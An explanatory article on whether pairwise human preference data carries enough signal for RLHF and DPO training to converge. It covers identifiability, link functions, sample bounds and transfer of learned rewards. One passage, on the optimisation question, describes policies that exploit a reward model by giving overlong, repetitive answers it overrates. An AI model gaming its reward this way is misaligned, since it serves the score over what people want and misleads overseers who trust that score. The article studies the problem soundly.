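# Whether preference-based human feedback carries enough signal for AI training to converge

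## What is preference feedback, and what would it mean for training to converge?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. Developers use it where nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour but most people can recognise it, such as in a helpful answer, a clear summary or a robot's backflip. People judge samples of the system's output, a second program learns from those judgements to score output, and training then pushes the system towards output that scores highly. Most often the judgement is a choice between two outputs. Preference feedback means human judgements that compare outputs, unlike ratings, which give each output its own mark.

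Developers ask for comparisons largely because people find them easy. Comparing is often both easier and more reliable than absolute scoring, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But a choice shows only which of two outputs someone preferred, not by how much or whether either was good. Whether that is enough information for training to converge on the intended behaviour depends partly on which of at least three meanings of "converge" is used.

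Two groups independently proposed learning from qualitative preferences in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) then made it work with deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. Each answer took three to five seconds. Feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment was enough for it to learn most of the tasks, and about an hour of feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

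In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) later applied the method to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3, and called the result InstructGPT. When both models had 175 billion parameters, evaluators preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

### From a choice to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer.

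In the standard vocabulary, the prompt $x$ is the situation and the response $y$ is the action. The policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible response. The reward function $r(x,y)$ scores how good each response is. Nobody observes this score, but the theory assumes that the person has such a scale in mind and that the choice reflects it.

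When behaviour runs over many steps, as with the robot, the goal is to maximise the return, which is the total reward along a trajectory (a whole course of behaviour). Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues write the return as $G=\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Theorists usually treat each chatbot prompt as a separate one-step problem, so the return equals the reward.

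RLHF normally starts from a model that can already answer questions passably. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, had them write good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and three more steps follow.

**Collecting comparisons.** The model produces several responses to a prompt, and people say which they prefer. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked the responses to about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking can be split into pairs, each with a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$.

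**Fitting a reward.** A reward model is a model trained on human judgements to estimate the reward function. Developers often build one by taking a pretrained language model, removing its last layer and attaching a new one that outputs a single number. To learn from choices, the reward model needs a link function, the rule that turns a difference in reward into the probability that a person prefers the better option. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, describe a comparison as the toss of a biased coin, where the link function $\sigma$ sets the bias. The usual choice for $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, which gives the Bradley–Terry model:

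$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. With a gap of 1, the better response wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference in points predicting who wins. The curve is an assumption about people, and it lets us infer the size of a reward gap from how often people choose each response. Christiano and colleagues adjusted it by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never exceeds 95%, however large the gap.

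Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each pair contributes a loss of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. If the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2 points higher, the loss for that pair is 0.13. If it scores the Zuma answer 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13, and training raises the Ramaphosa answer's score relative to the Zuma answer's.

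**Optimising the policy.** The language model now answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (traditionally proximal policy optimization, or PPO) shifts the policy in small steps towards higher scores. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

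The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is reliable only for responses similar to the ones people compared.

The exact solution to this objective is a policy that multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is 1. Suppose the reference model gives the Zuma answer twice as often as the correct answer, Ramaphosa, and the reward gap is 2 in Ramaphosa's favour. With $\beta=1$, the odds shift by a factor of $e^2\approx 7.4$, and the correct answer becomes 3.7 times as common as the wrong one. With $\beta=0.5$, it becomes about 27 times as common. Computing this policy directly is impractical for a real language model because rescaling requires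 a sum over every possible response, so the third step uses reinforcement learning instead.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round the sum. They solved the same formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is the intractable sum. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, and the Bradley–Terry model depends only on such differences. The probability of each human choice therefore depends only on the policy and the reference policy, and training can adjust the policy directly to make the recorded choices likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges the last two steps into one, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least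 as well as RLHF with PPO. DPO simplifies training but adds no information, because it uses the same comparisons and makes the same assumption about how people choose.

### What human comparisons do in current systems

For some tasks, a program can now supply the reward by checking a mathematical answer or running code, then returning 1 for success and 0 for failure. Liu and colleagues regard such verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF, since a checker captures only a narrow notion of quality and does not measure tone, helpfulness or style. Developers also use language models instead of human judges because the models are much cheaper, though many systems keep some human supervision as an anchor.

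The laboratories' own documents are consistent with this picture, though they give limited detail. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2 July 2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, up to Gemini 3.5 Flash. It lists instruction-tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data among the material for post-training (the stage after a model has learned from bulk text), but gives no proportions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* has the same list.

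Google's advice to customers who adapt Gemini models is more explicit about which method suits which task. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends tuning on pairs of preferred and rejected responses when preferences are subjective and hard to define. *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* suggests reinforcement learning for puzzles and mathematics, and mentions human feedback as a possible source of reward for creative writing. Google may train its own models differently.

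OpenAI's statements are vaguer. In the system card for GPT-5.6 (July 2026), OpenAI lists data from users, human trainers and researchers, and says its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. In the card for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), OpenAI credits better alignment partly to changes in grading during reinforcement learning. OpenAI doesn't separate human comparisons from other sources of reward in either card. We can say with some confidence that human preferences remain part of training at Google, and that their natural use is on tasks where no program can check the answer.

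### How much one choice can carry

A choice between two responses has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. It carries the full bit only if both outcomes looked equally likely beforehand and the person's answer contains no randomness. A ranking of four responses has 24 possible outcomes, so it carries at most about 4.6 bits. Wang and colleagues observe that anyone who knows the rewards can work out the preference, which is why learning from preferences looks harder than learning from rewards.

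Preference feedback can be enough to train on even though each answer carries little information. In the simulated robot experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained on 700 human answers per task. A contractor could prefer either clip, call them equal or decline to compare them, so each answer carried at most two bits. The feedback for each task therefore came to no more than 1,400 bits, about the size of a 175-character text message. That can be enough because a reward model applies what it learns from one clip to similar ones. In the ideal case, 20 well-chosen binary answers can single out one reward function from a million candidates, but only if the candidates predict different answers. If two reward functions lead to exactly the same choices, asking more people cannot distinguish them.

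### Three meanings of "converge"

When engineers say that training has converged, they often mean that the loss has stopped falling. A flat loss curve shows that the optimiser has settled, but it is not evidence that the model has learned what people wanted. Establishing that requires answering three separate questions.

A reward function is **identifiable** if unlimited data of a given kind determine it uniquely, and partially identifiable if they only narrow it to a set of candidates. Strictly speaking, preference data don't determine the reward function uniquely even under the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the Zuma answer deserves a reward of 1 and the Ramaphosa answer 3. If we change these to 101 and 103, the gap is still 2, so the model predicts the same choice probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues state that, in general, two reward functions produce the same distribution of preferences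 if they differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt.

They also prove that two such functions have the same optimal policy under the KL penalty, so the ambiguity is harmless for training. An optimal policy may thus be learnable even when the exact reward is not. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a general test. The ambiguity that remains with unlimited data is harmless for an application if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result there. The same data may therefore be enough for one purpose but not for another. For example, a developer who wants to know whether either answer is good enough to publish needs to tell 3 from 103.

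**Estimation** concerns whether a finite number of judgements gets close to the answer fast enough. One pair is not enough. In the South African example, the winning answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and a single choice cannot show which of these qualities made it win. Further comparisons can separate them if the data include short correct answers and long wrong ones. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of judgements needed when the link function is known and nowhere too flat. For a class of reward functions of given complexity, halving the tolerated error in the reward roughly quadruples the bound. The bound does not grow with the number of practice runs that the reinforcement learning algorithm needs, which helps because practice runs are easier to obtain than human judgements.

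Other results measure regret, which is how much reward a learner loses compared with the best fixed policy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method whose total regret over $T$ rounds of comparison grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero at the same rate as for a learner that sees numerical rewards. The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and its bound contains the factor $e^{2r_{\max}+r_{\max}/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ limits the size of the feature weights. With $r_{\max}=2$ and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 26 billion. Because this is an upper bound, actual performance may be far better, but the matching rate does not guarantee that a learner needs as few judgements with comparisons as with numerical rewards.

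The **optimisation** question is whether training on the learned reward produces a good policy. Training may stall, or it may maximise the estimated reward by favouring responses that the estimate overrates. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can predict held-out comparisons accurately and still fail at this stage, because the optimised policy produces responses that were rare or absent in the data. For example, a reward model that had learned to credit length along with correctness might do well on ordinary pairs of answers, but a policy trained hard against it would learn to give needlessly long answers. Researchers have observed RLHF producing repetitive and overlong responses that the reward model scores highly and people rate poorly.

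## How can a choice between two options reveal how much better one is?

A single choice shows only which option is better (ordinal information). In RLHF, information about how much better it is (cardinal information) comes from inconsistency in people's choices. If people choose response A over response B 99 times in 100, A is probably much better, but if they choose it only 55 times, the two are probably close.

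If A beats B in a share $p$ of comparisons, solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the reward gap gives

$$r(A)-r(B)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A 70% win rate implies a gap of 0.847, and an 80% win rate implies 1.386. These gaps can be added, so if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A is 2.234 above C and should beat it 90.3% of the time. A developer can test the model by measuring how often A actually beats C.

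The formula can measure the gap precisely only if people choose the worse option fairly often. A win rate of 99% implies a gap of 4.6 and 99.9% implies 6.9, and it takes many answers to tell those two rates apart. If A wins all of 100 comparisons, we can be 95% confident that the gap is at least 3.5, but the data put no upper limit on it. Real datasets typically contain just one comparison for any pair of responses, as *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) points out. One comparison can't show a win rate, so the reward model has to estimate it by pooling similar pairs.

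### Why the size of a gap matters

To choose one response to one prompt, a system needs only a ranking of the responses if the consequences are certain, but when they are uncertain, it also matters how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose someone asks a chatbot a tax question. It can give a specific answer, which is very useful if right and harmful if wrong, or general advice that is mildly useful either way. Everyone may agree on the order (right answer, general advice, wrong answer) and still not know whether the chatbot should risk the specific answer.

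Let $d_1$ be the gap between the best outcome and the middle one, and $d_2$ the gap between the middle one and the worst. A gamble that gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise has a higher expected reward than the sure middle outcome when

$$p>\frac{d_2}{d_1+d_2}$$

With gaps of 0.847 and 1.386, the chatbot should answer specifically if it has more than a 62.1% chance of being right. The same arithmetic applies when training improves a model on one prompt and makes it worse on another.

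### Evaluators who never make mistakes

Wang and colleagues give two examples in which even perfect knowledge of the win rates doesn't determine the best policy. In one, there are three outcomes, and people prefer the better of any two 100% of the time.

Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 for the best, middle and worst outcomes fit these answers perfectly, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. But the two sets lead to different choices when the policy can take either the middle outcome, which is worth 0, or a 50/50 gamble on the best and the worst. Under the first set the gamble is worth −0.25, so the policy should take the middle outcome. Under the second it is worth +0.25, so the policy should gamble. A wrong guess lowers the expected reward by 0.25, a sixth of the range from worst to best.

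Asking more people to compare the same three outcomes wouldn't help, because the answers are already certain. The middle outcome's reward could lie anywhere between the other two, so for any gamble between the best and worst outcomes, some rewards consistent with the answers favour the gamble and others favour the sure middle outcome. Flawless evaluators can therefore be less informative than slightly careless ones. This is also why the positive theorem of Wang and colleagues assumes that the link function's slope never falls below some positive minimum.

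### The same win rates under two link functions

Mistakes help only if we know how their frequency depends on the gap. In the other example, the best outcome beats the middle one 70% of the time, the middle beats the worst 80%, and the best beats the worst 90.3%. Bradley–Terry predicts exactly these rates for gaps of 0.847 and 1.386, so checking the third rate would reveal no problem.

But a second link function also fits. It adds 10 percentage points to the win rate for each extra 0.1 of reward until the gap reaches 0.3, and about 5 points after that. The two gaps are then 0.2 and 0.3. The difference in units is harmless, since multiplying every reward by the same number doesn't change which gamble is best. But the ratio of the two gaps matters, and it is 1.64 under the logistic curve and 1.5 under the second function.

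| | Logistic link | Second link |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus middle (70% win rate) | 0.847 | 0.2 |
| Middle minus worst (80%) | 1.386 | 0.3 |
| Best minus worst (90.3%) | 2.234 | 0.5 |
| Chance of the best outcome that justifies gambling | above 62.1% | above 60% |
| Value of a gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome | −0.024 | +0.005 |

The middle outcome is worth 0 in both columns. A policy offered a gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome and a 39% chance of the worst should therefore refuse it under the logistic link and accept it under the other. (Wang and colleagues print these two probabilities the wrong way round. With a 39% chance of the best outcome, the gamble is worth −0.515 or −0.105, so the sure outcome wins under both links and the example doesn't work.)

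In this example the ambiguity matters little. The two links lead to different choices only when the chance of the best outcome is between 60% and 62.1%, and at 61% the wrong choice loses about 1% of the range from worst to best. But other curves are possible. If we know only that a bigger gap produces a higher win rate, gaps of 0.1 and 0.9 also fit, and then the policy should gamble only if its chance of the best outcome is above 90%. The three win rates establish only that the lower gap is larger, which error-free choices would not reveal. A gamble with a 50% chance or less of the best outcome is therefore a mistake.

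### Do people's mistakes track the size of the difference?

Choices can reveal how much better one option is, up to a point, because people pick the better option more often when the difference is larger. Psychologists have long found this when people compare two stimuli, such as lights or sounds, and *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) calls it perhaps one of the most robust facts in all of psychology. It also holds for matters of taste and for gambling. In 1951, Mosteller and Nogee found that people took the better side of a bet more often as the estimated difference in utility grew. In an experiment described in *Sensitivity of reaction time to the magnitude of rewards*, people saw each pair of options four times and made the same choice all four times in 75% of cases. They were more consistent when the expected rewards were further apart.

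Bradley–Terry needs something stronger, however. It assumes that two pairs with the same reward gap have the same win rate, whatever the options are. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, provide good evidence against this. They argue that comparisons are hard when they involve tradeoffs, and one of their illustrations uses phone plans:

- Plan Y costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte.
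- Plan X costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte.
- Plan Z costs $32 a month plus $1.60 per gigabyte.

For someone who uses 11.35 gigabytes a month, X and Z both save about $11.30 compared with Y. X is obviously better than Y, because it costs only five cents more in fixed fees and a dollar less per gigabyte, but seeing that Z is better than Y takes arithmetic. In Shubatt and Yang's model, the win rate depends on the difference in value divided by a measure of how dissimilar the options are. That measure adds up the advantages and disadvantages without letting them cancel. The ratio is 0.99 for X against Y and 0.21 for Z against Y, so the model predicts many more mistakes in the second comparison, even though the savings are the same.

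Shubatt and Yang tested whether harder tradeoffs make choices less consistent by paying people to choose the cheaper phone plan for a customer with known usage. Every problem had a correct answer, so they could measure the difference in value exactly. When people faced the same problem twice, they switched answers about 5% of the time if one plan was better in nearly every respect, and more than four times as often when the tradeoffs were hardest. Controlling for the difference in value left this relationship unchanged. If we treat repeated answers as independent, switching 5% of the time corresponds to a win rate of about 97% for the plan chosen more often, and switching 20% of the time to about 89%. A Bradley–Terry model would convert those win rates into reward gaps of 3.6 and 2.1, even if the true gap were the same for both pairs. Shubatt and Yang also found similar patterns in choices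 between lotteries and between payments at different dates. The numbers may not carry over to chatbot responses, but long responses differ in many ways at once, so they seem likely to have the same problem.

The opposite error may be worse. Whitfill and Slocum imagine two pairs of responses. In the first, the responses differ only by an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. The worse response would lose nearly every time in both pairs, so Bradley–Terry would assign similar gaps to a trivial mistake and a dangerous one. According to Shubatt and Yang's model, this happens because there is no tradeoff to weigh when one option is at least as good in every respect, so the choice is easy however small the improvement.

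Whitfill and Slocum also asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with a 56% smaller squared error than a model trained on choices alone. This suggests that the choices missed some information about strength of preference, though the test favoured the first model because it was trained on the quantity being predicted. They also found that the amounts didn't follow a logistic distribution. This is weaker evidence against Bradley–Terry, which makes an assumption about the noise in each comparison but not about how reward gaps vary from pair to pair.

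Noise can even hide which option is better. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* gives an example of someone choosing between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. The person's taste for risk fluctuates, and they prefer the $5 about 60% of the time. Their preference for the gamble is sometimes strong (a utility gap of up to about 3), whereas the gap in favour of the $5 never exceeds about 0.66. Once ordinary random error is added, they choose the gamble 53% of the time. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on whether training should follow the person's usual preference or the average strength of preference.

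Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that choices reveal nothing about preferences without assumptions about the noise. They propose using response times as well, because people decide faster when the difference between the options feels larger. If at every moment more people have already chosen X than Y, then X has the higher average utility, whatever the shape of the noise. The method would be harder to use for chatbots, because the time someone takes to choose between responses depends heavily on how much there is to read.

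### Learning without knowing the link function

If every pair shares the same link function, comparisons can reveal the relative sizes of gaps even when the function's shape is unknown. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. These two gaps must be equal, so the gap between A and C is twice as large as either. If A beats C 82% of the time, then any other pair with an 82% win rate also has a gap twice as large as a pair with a 70% win rate. With enough options at different distances from one another, we can measure relative gaps as finely as we like.

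Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves a version of this for language models. If the data contain enough triples of responses to the same prompt, with reward gaps of enough different sizes, they determine the rewards up to one overall scale and an additive constant for each prompt. That is enough to find the best policy if the developer limits how far the policy may move from the reference model, because rescaling the rewards doesn't change which policy is best. In Wang and colleagues' second example, three outcomes were too few to measure how much better one was than another.

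Adding outcomes would settle that example in principle. An outcome exactly halfway between the best and the middle ones should beat the middle one 60.4% of the time under the logistic link and 60% under the other. But distinguishing those rates reliably would take roughly 50,000 answers.

Kallus also used simulated evaluators to test what happens when the assumed link is wrong. One family of links ranged from the logistic curve to a curve where evaluators barely noticed small differences. At that extreme, the better option won only 56% of the time when the gap was 1, but 94% when it was 2. DPO, which assumes the logistic curve, performed worse as the link moved away from it. Kallus's methods, which estimate the curve or compare the gap in one pair with the gap in another, were generally less affected. The same pattern appeared in a small test with a 0.6-billion-parameter language model, 5,000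 prompts and a reward model standing in for people. All the simulated evaluators shared one link, so neither test covered the problem that Shubatt and Yang found.

If the noise in people's choices varies from pair to pair, and we know only that the better option wins more than half the time, a 70% win rate for one pair can't be compared with a 70% win rate for another. Win rates then no longer measure how much better one option is. Kallus concludes that the data reveal little more than which response in each pair is better, except when the possible reward functions are very simple, such as weighted sums of known features.

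Another approach improves the policy without estimating the size of any gap. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, make a small random change to the policy's parameters, collect behaviour from the old and new versions, and ask evaluators which is better. The policy moves in the direction of the change if most prefer the new version, or in the opposite direction if most prefer the old one. Because the majority vote is used only to choose the direction, the method doesn't require a known link function.

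Zhang and Ying prove that this converges to a stationary policy, meaning one where the expected return is flat with respect to small changes in the parameters. Such a policy need not be the best one. The proof assumes that a single smooth link function applies to all comparisons, that it rises strictly with the gap and treats the two options symmetrically, and that its slope at zero is positive. The expected return must also vary smoothly with the policy's parameters. The error bound is

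$$\sqrt d\cdot\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac HT}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma'(0)}\,N^{1/4}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_D}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $H$ the length of each trajectory, $T$ the number of updates and $N$ the number of votes per update. The slope $\sigma'(0)$ measures how well evaluators distinguish options that are nearly equal. Halving the second term takes 16 times as many votes. The factor $\sqrt d$ is over 30,000 for a model with a billion parameters, so the bound guarantees little for large language models, although actual performance may be much better.

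The last term, $\varepsilon_D$, is the difference in expected return below which evaluators may fail to identify the better policy. It depends on $D$, the number of trajectories from each policy that an evaluator sees at once. The gambling problem returns when $D=1$. Suppose one policy always produces the middle outcome from Wang and colleagues' second example, and the other takes the gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome. If evaluators see one outcome from each, the gamble wins $0.61\times0.7+0.39\times0.2=50.5\%$ of the time. A majority vote among many evaluators would therefore favour the gamble, even though the sure outcome is better under the logistic link.

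Zhang and Ying address this by having evaluators compare batches, and they assume that evaluators respond to each batch's average return. As the batches grow, the averages approach the true expected returns, and the vote picks the better policy. But an evaluator who can compare averages is already weighing large gains against small losses, which takes the information that single comparisons lacked about how much better one option is. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to average large batches accurately.

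Zhang and Ying trained two simulated robots with artificial evaluators. A rival method that assumed the logistic link did slightly better than Sign-SZPO when that assumption was correct. When the evaluators switched to a linear link, the rival's average return on the HalfCheetah robot fell by 22%, from 1,734 to 1,346, while Sign-SZPO's fell by 3%, from 1,589 to 1,542. On the Hopper robot, the rival's return fell by 8% and Sign-SZPO's by 2%. Each update used only one comparison between two single trajectories, far less than the theory requires. But these environments involve little chance, so the experiments hardly tested whether the method can choose correctly between a gamble and a sure outcome.

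## Which objectives do comparisons leave indistinguishable, and when does that matter?

However many comparisons people make, several reward functions usually fit them equally well. Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions different kinds of data leave indistinguishable, and when the differences between them matter. They treat a data source as a function $f$ that turns a reward function into data. For example, $f(R)$ could be the win rates that $R$ predicts for every pair of trajectories. If the true reward function is $R^*$, a learner with unlimited data learns only $f(R^*)$, so it could settle on any $R'$ with $f(R')=f(R^*)$. Grouping all possible reward functions by the data they produce gives what Skalse and colleagues call an invariance partition.

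Now let $g(R)$ be whatever the developer wants to compute from the reward function, such as an optimal policy. The test for harmless ambiguity, that every reward function fitting the data must lead to the same result, then becomes

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

If two reward functions produce the same data, anything calculated from those data will also be the same for both, so we can't tell them apart by processing the data differently.

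### Rewards that differ without changing the best policy

The most important harmless difference is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Suppose a robot walks from a starting state through a middle state to a goal, earning 1 for the first step and 10 for the second. With a discount of 0.9, its return is $1+0.9\times10=10$. If we give the middle state a potential of 5 and the other states 0, entering the middle state adds $0.9\times5=4.5$, so the first step earns 5.5. Leaving it subtracts 5, so the second step earns 5. The return is still $5.5+0.9\times5=10$.

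The potentials of intermediate states cancel in the same way, so over $n$ steps shaping changes the return by $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$. Over a whole trajectory, the first term vanishes, either because discounting shrinks it to zero or because the task ends in a state with potential 0. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which no policy can affect because the policy doesn't choose the starting state. Shaping therefore preserves the optimal policies for any transition probabilities, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows.

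Chatbot training has a simple version of this ambiguity. The prompt is the starting state and the task ends after the response, so shaping subtracts the same amount from every response to a given prompt. Rafailov and colleagues found this version harmless when they derived DPO.

### What each kind of comparison reveals

Skalse and colleagues consider comparisons of whole trajectories and of segments, which are stretches of a trajectory such as short video clips. Their noisy evaluators follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference in return determines how often each option wins. Their error-free evaluators always choose the option with the higher return. The table shows what remains undetermined after unlimited answers. An impossible transition is a step that can't happen in the environment, and an unreachable one can't happen on any trajectory from a starting state.

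| What people compare | What their answers leave open | Do they fix the optimal policy in that environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Segments, with noise | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
| Whole trajectories, with noise | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state; rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Segments, without error | At least the overall scale and impossible transitions; in some environments, much more | Not always |
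| Whole trajectories, without error | At least the overall scale, the same potential shaping and unreachable transitions; in some environments, more | Not always |
| Lotteries over whole trajectories, without error | The overall scale, the same potential shaping and unreachable transitions | Yes |

Noisy segment comparisons reveal so much because Skalse and colleagues allow segments of any length, including zero. If people prefer a step to an empty segment 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that step a reward of 1. Real evaluators rarely make this comparison, so the result is best read as an upper limit on what segment comparisons can reveal.

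Noisy answers are more informative than error-free ones here because the frequency of mistakes indicates how much better one option is than the other. Error-free answers can still contain some cardinal information, because rewards add up along a segment. Suppose one action earns 1 and another earns 1.9, with a discount factor of 0.9. Taking the first action twice earns $1+0.9=1.9$, so people are indifferent between that and taking the second action once. This tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards, but not every environment contains such ties.

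*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of Wang and colleagues' gambling problem. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal probability. The risky action is optimal if a win is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9, yet people who compare outcomes rank them the same way in both cases.

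Asking people to choose between lotteries solves this without relying on mistakes. A developer could offer someone a choice between the safe outcome and gambles with different chances of winning, and find the chance at which they are indifferent. If a loss is worth −10, a win must be worth 11 when that chance is 10/21 (about 48%) and 9 when it is 10/19 (about 53%). The method requires people to weigh probabilities consistently, which Skalse and colleagues assume.

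### When the reward moves to a new environment

Developers often learn a reward function in one environment, such as a simulator, and use it in another, where ambiguity that was harmless in the first can become serious. Suppose an action in the simulator leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and either outcome is truly worth 1. Data that depend only on the action's average reward would be the same if X were worth 101 and Y were worth −99, which also average 1. On a real robot, the probabilities may differ, but the action is still worth 1. The wrong reward function values it at 81 if the robot reaches X 90% of the time, and at −79 if the robot reaches X only 10% of the time.

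Skalse and colleagues prove that this error can be arbitrarily large. If we choose any average reward for each action whose outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, some reward function produces exactly those averages while fitting the old environment perfectly. Such a function exists because the old and new averages are two different equations in the rewards for the possible outcomes, and both can always hold at once.

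The result covers any data that can be computed from a Q-function, which gives the expected return after taking an action in a given state. A Q-function averages over what happens next, so it contains no information about how the reward divides between X and Y. Demonstrations can be computed from a Q-function, whether the demonstrator always acts optimally or only chooses better actions more often.

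Noisy comparisons of returns are more informative, because people can compare a trajectory that reached X with one that reached Y. The learned reward can therefore transfer if the discount stays the same and the new environment allows no transitions that were unreachable before. Potential shaping is harmless under any transition probabilities. But if a robot trained in simulation can fall down a staircase that the simulator lacked, the comparisons contain no information about how bad the fall would be.

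The theorem also depends on letting the reward vary with the state an action leads to. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, it can't be shifted between X and Y, so this source of ambiguity disappears. But assuming this form helps developers only if people's real objective has it.

Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. If the data also showed that the action averages 1 when X occurs 90% of the time, the two equations would give X and Y a reward of 1 each. Variety matters even when the transition probabilities aren't in doubt. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids with the same kinds of cell in different layouts. Feedback in one grid yields a reward function that works in both, while even unlimited feedback in the other leaves ambiguity that can cause failure. For example, if every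 route through a grid crosses exactly one gray cell, comparing routes can't reveal what a gray cell is worth.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that chooses the environment for the next demonstration by estimating how informative that demonstration would be. It needed substantially fewer demonstrations than a method that didn't choose environments. The tests used small environments and rewards that were weighted sums of known features, so the method remains unproven for chatbot reward models.

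### Do people judge the outcome or the decision?

The theorems about comparisons assume that people judge a segment by its partial return, meaning the total reward within it. Knox and colleagues argue that people often judge the quality of the decisions instead. Let $V^*(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ under the best policy, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ first and acting optimally afterwards. The regret of a segment $\sigma$ is

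$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One segment shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. But each step away loses one point and adds a step back that loses another, so the second segment has a regret of 4 and the first has none. With the logistic link, the regret model predicts that people will choose the first segment 98% of the time. The two models also differ when luck affects the outcome. A winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but buying it was a bad decision if tickets lose money on average.

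Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based comparisons of every pair of segments of a given length identify the optimal policies, even if evaluators never make mistakes and even if the discount is unknown. Optimal segments are exactly those with zero regret, so they always rank first. In the example of the risky action, both of its outcomes tie for first place if a win is worth 11, and the safe action ranks first if a win is worth 9, so the ranking now shows which action to take.

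Comparisons based on partial return can fail to identify the optimal policies even when people's answers are noisy. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes the partial returns of two equally long segments by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the win rate. But in the robot's task, it turns a loss of 1 point per step into a gain of 1, so the best policy is now to avoid the goal forever. This is consistent with the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which allows segments of different lengths, because comparing those would reveal the change. Comparisons of one-step segments also give no information about how much later rewards should count.

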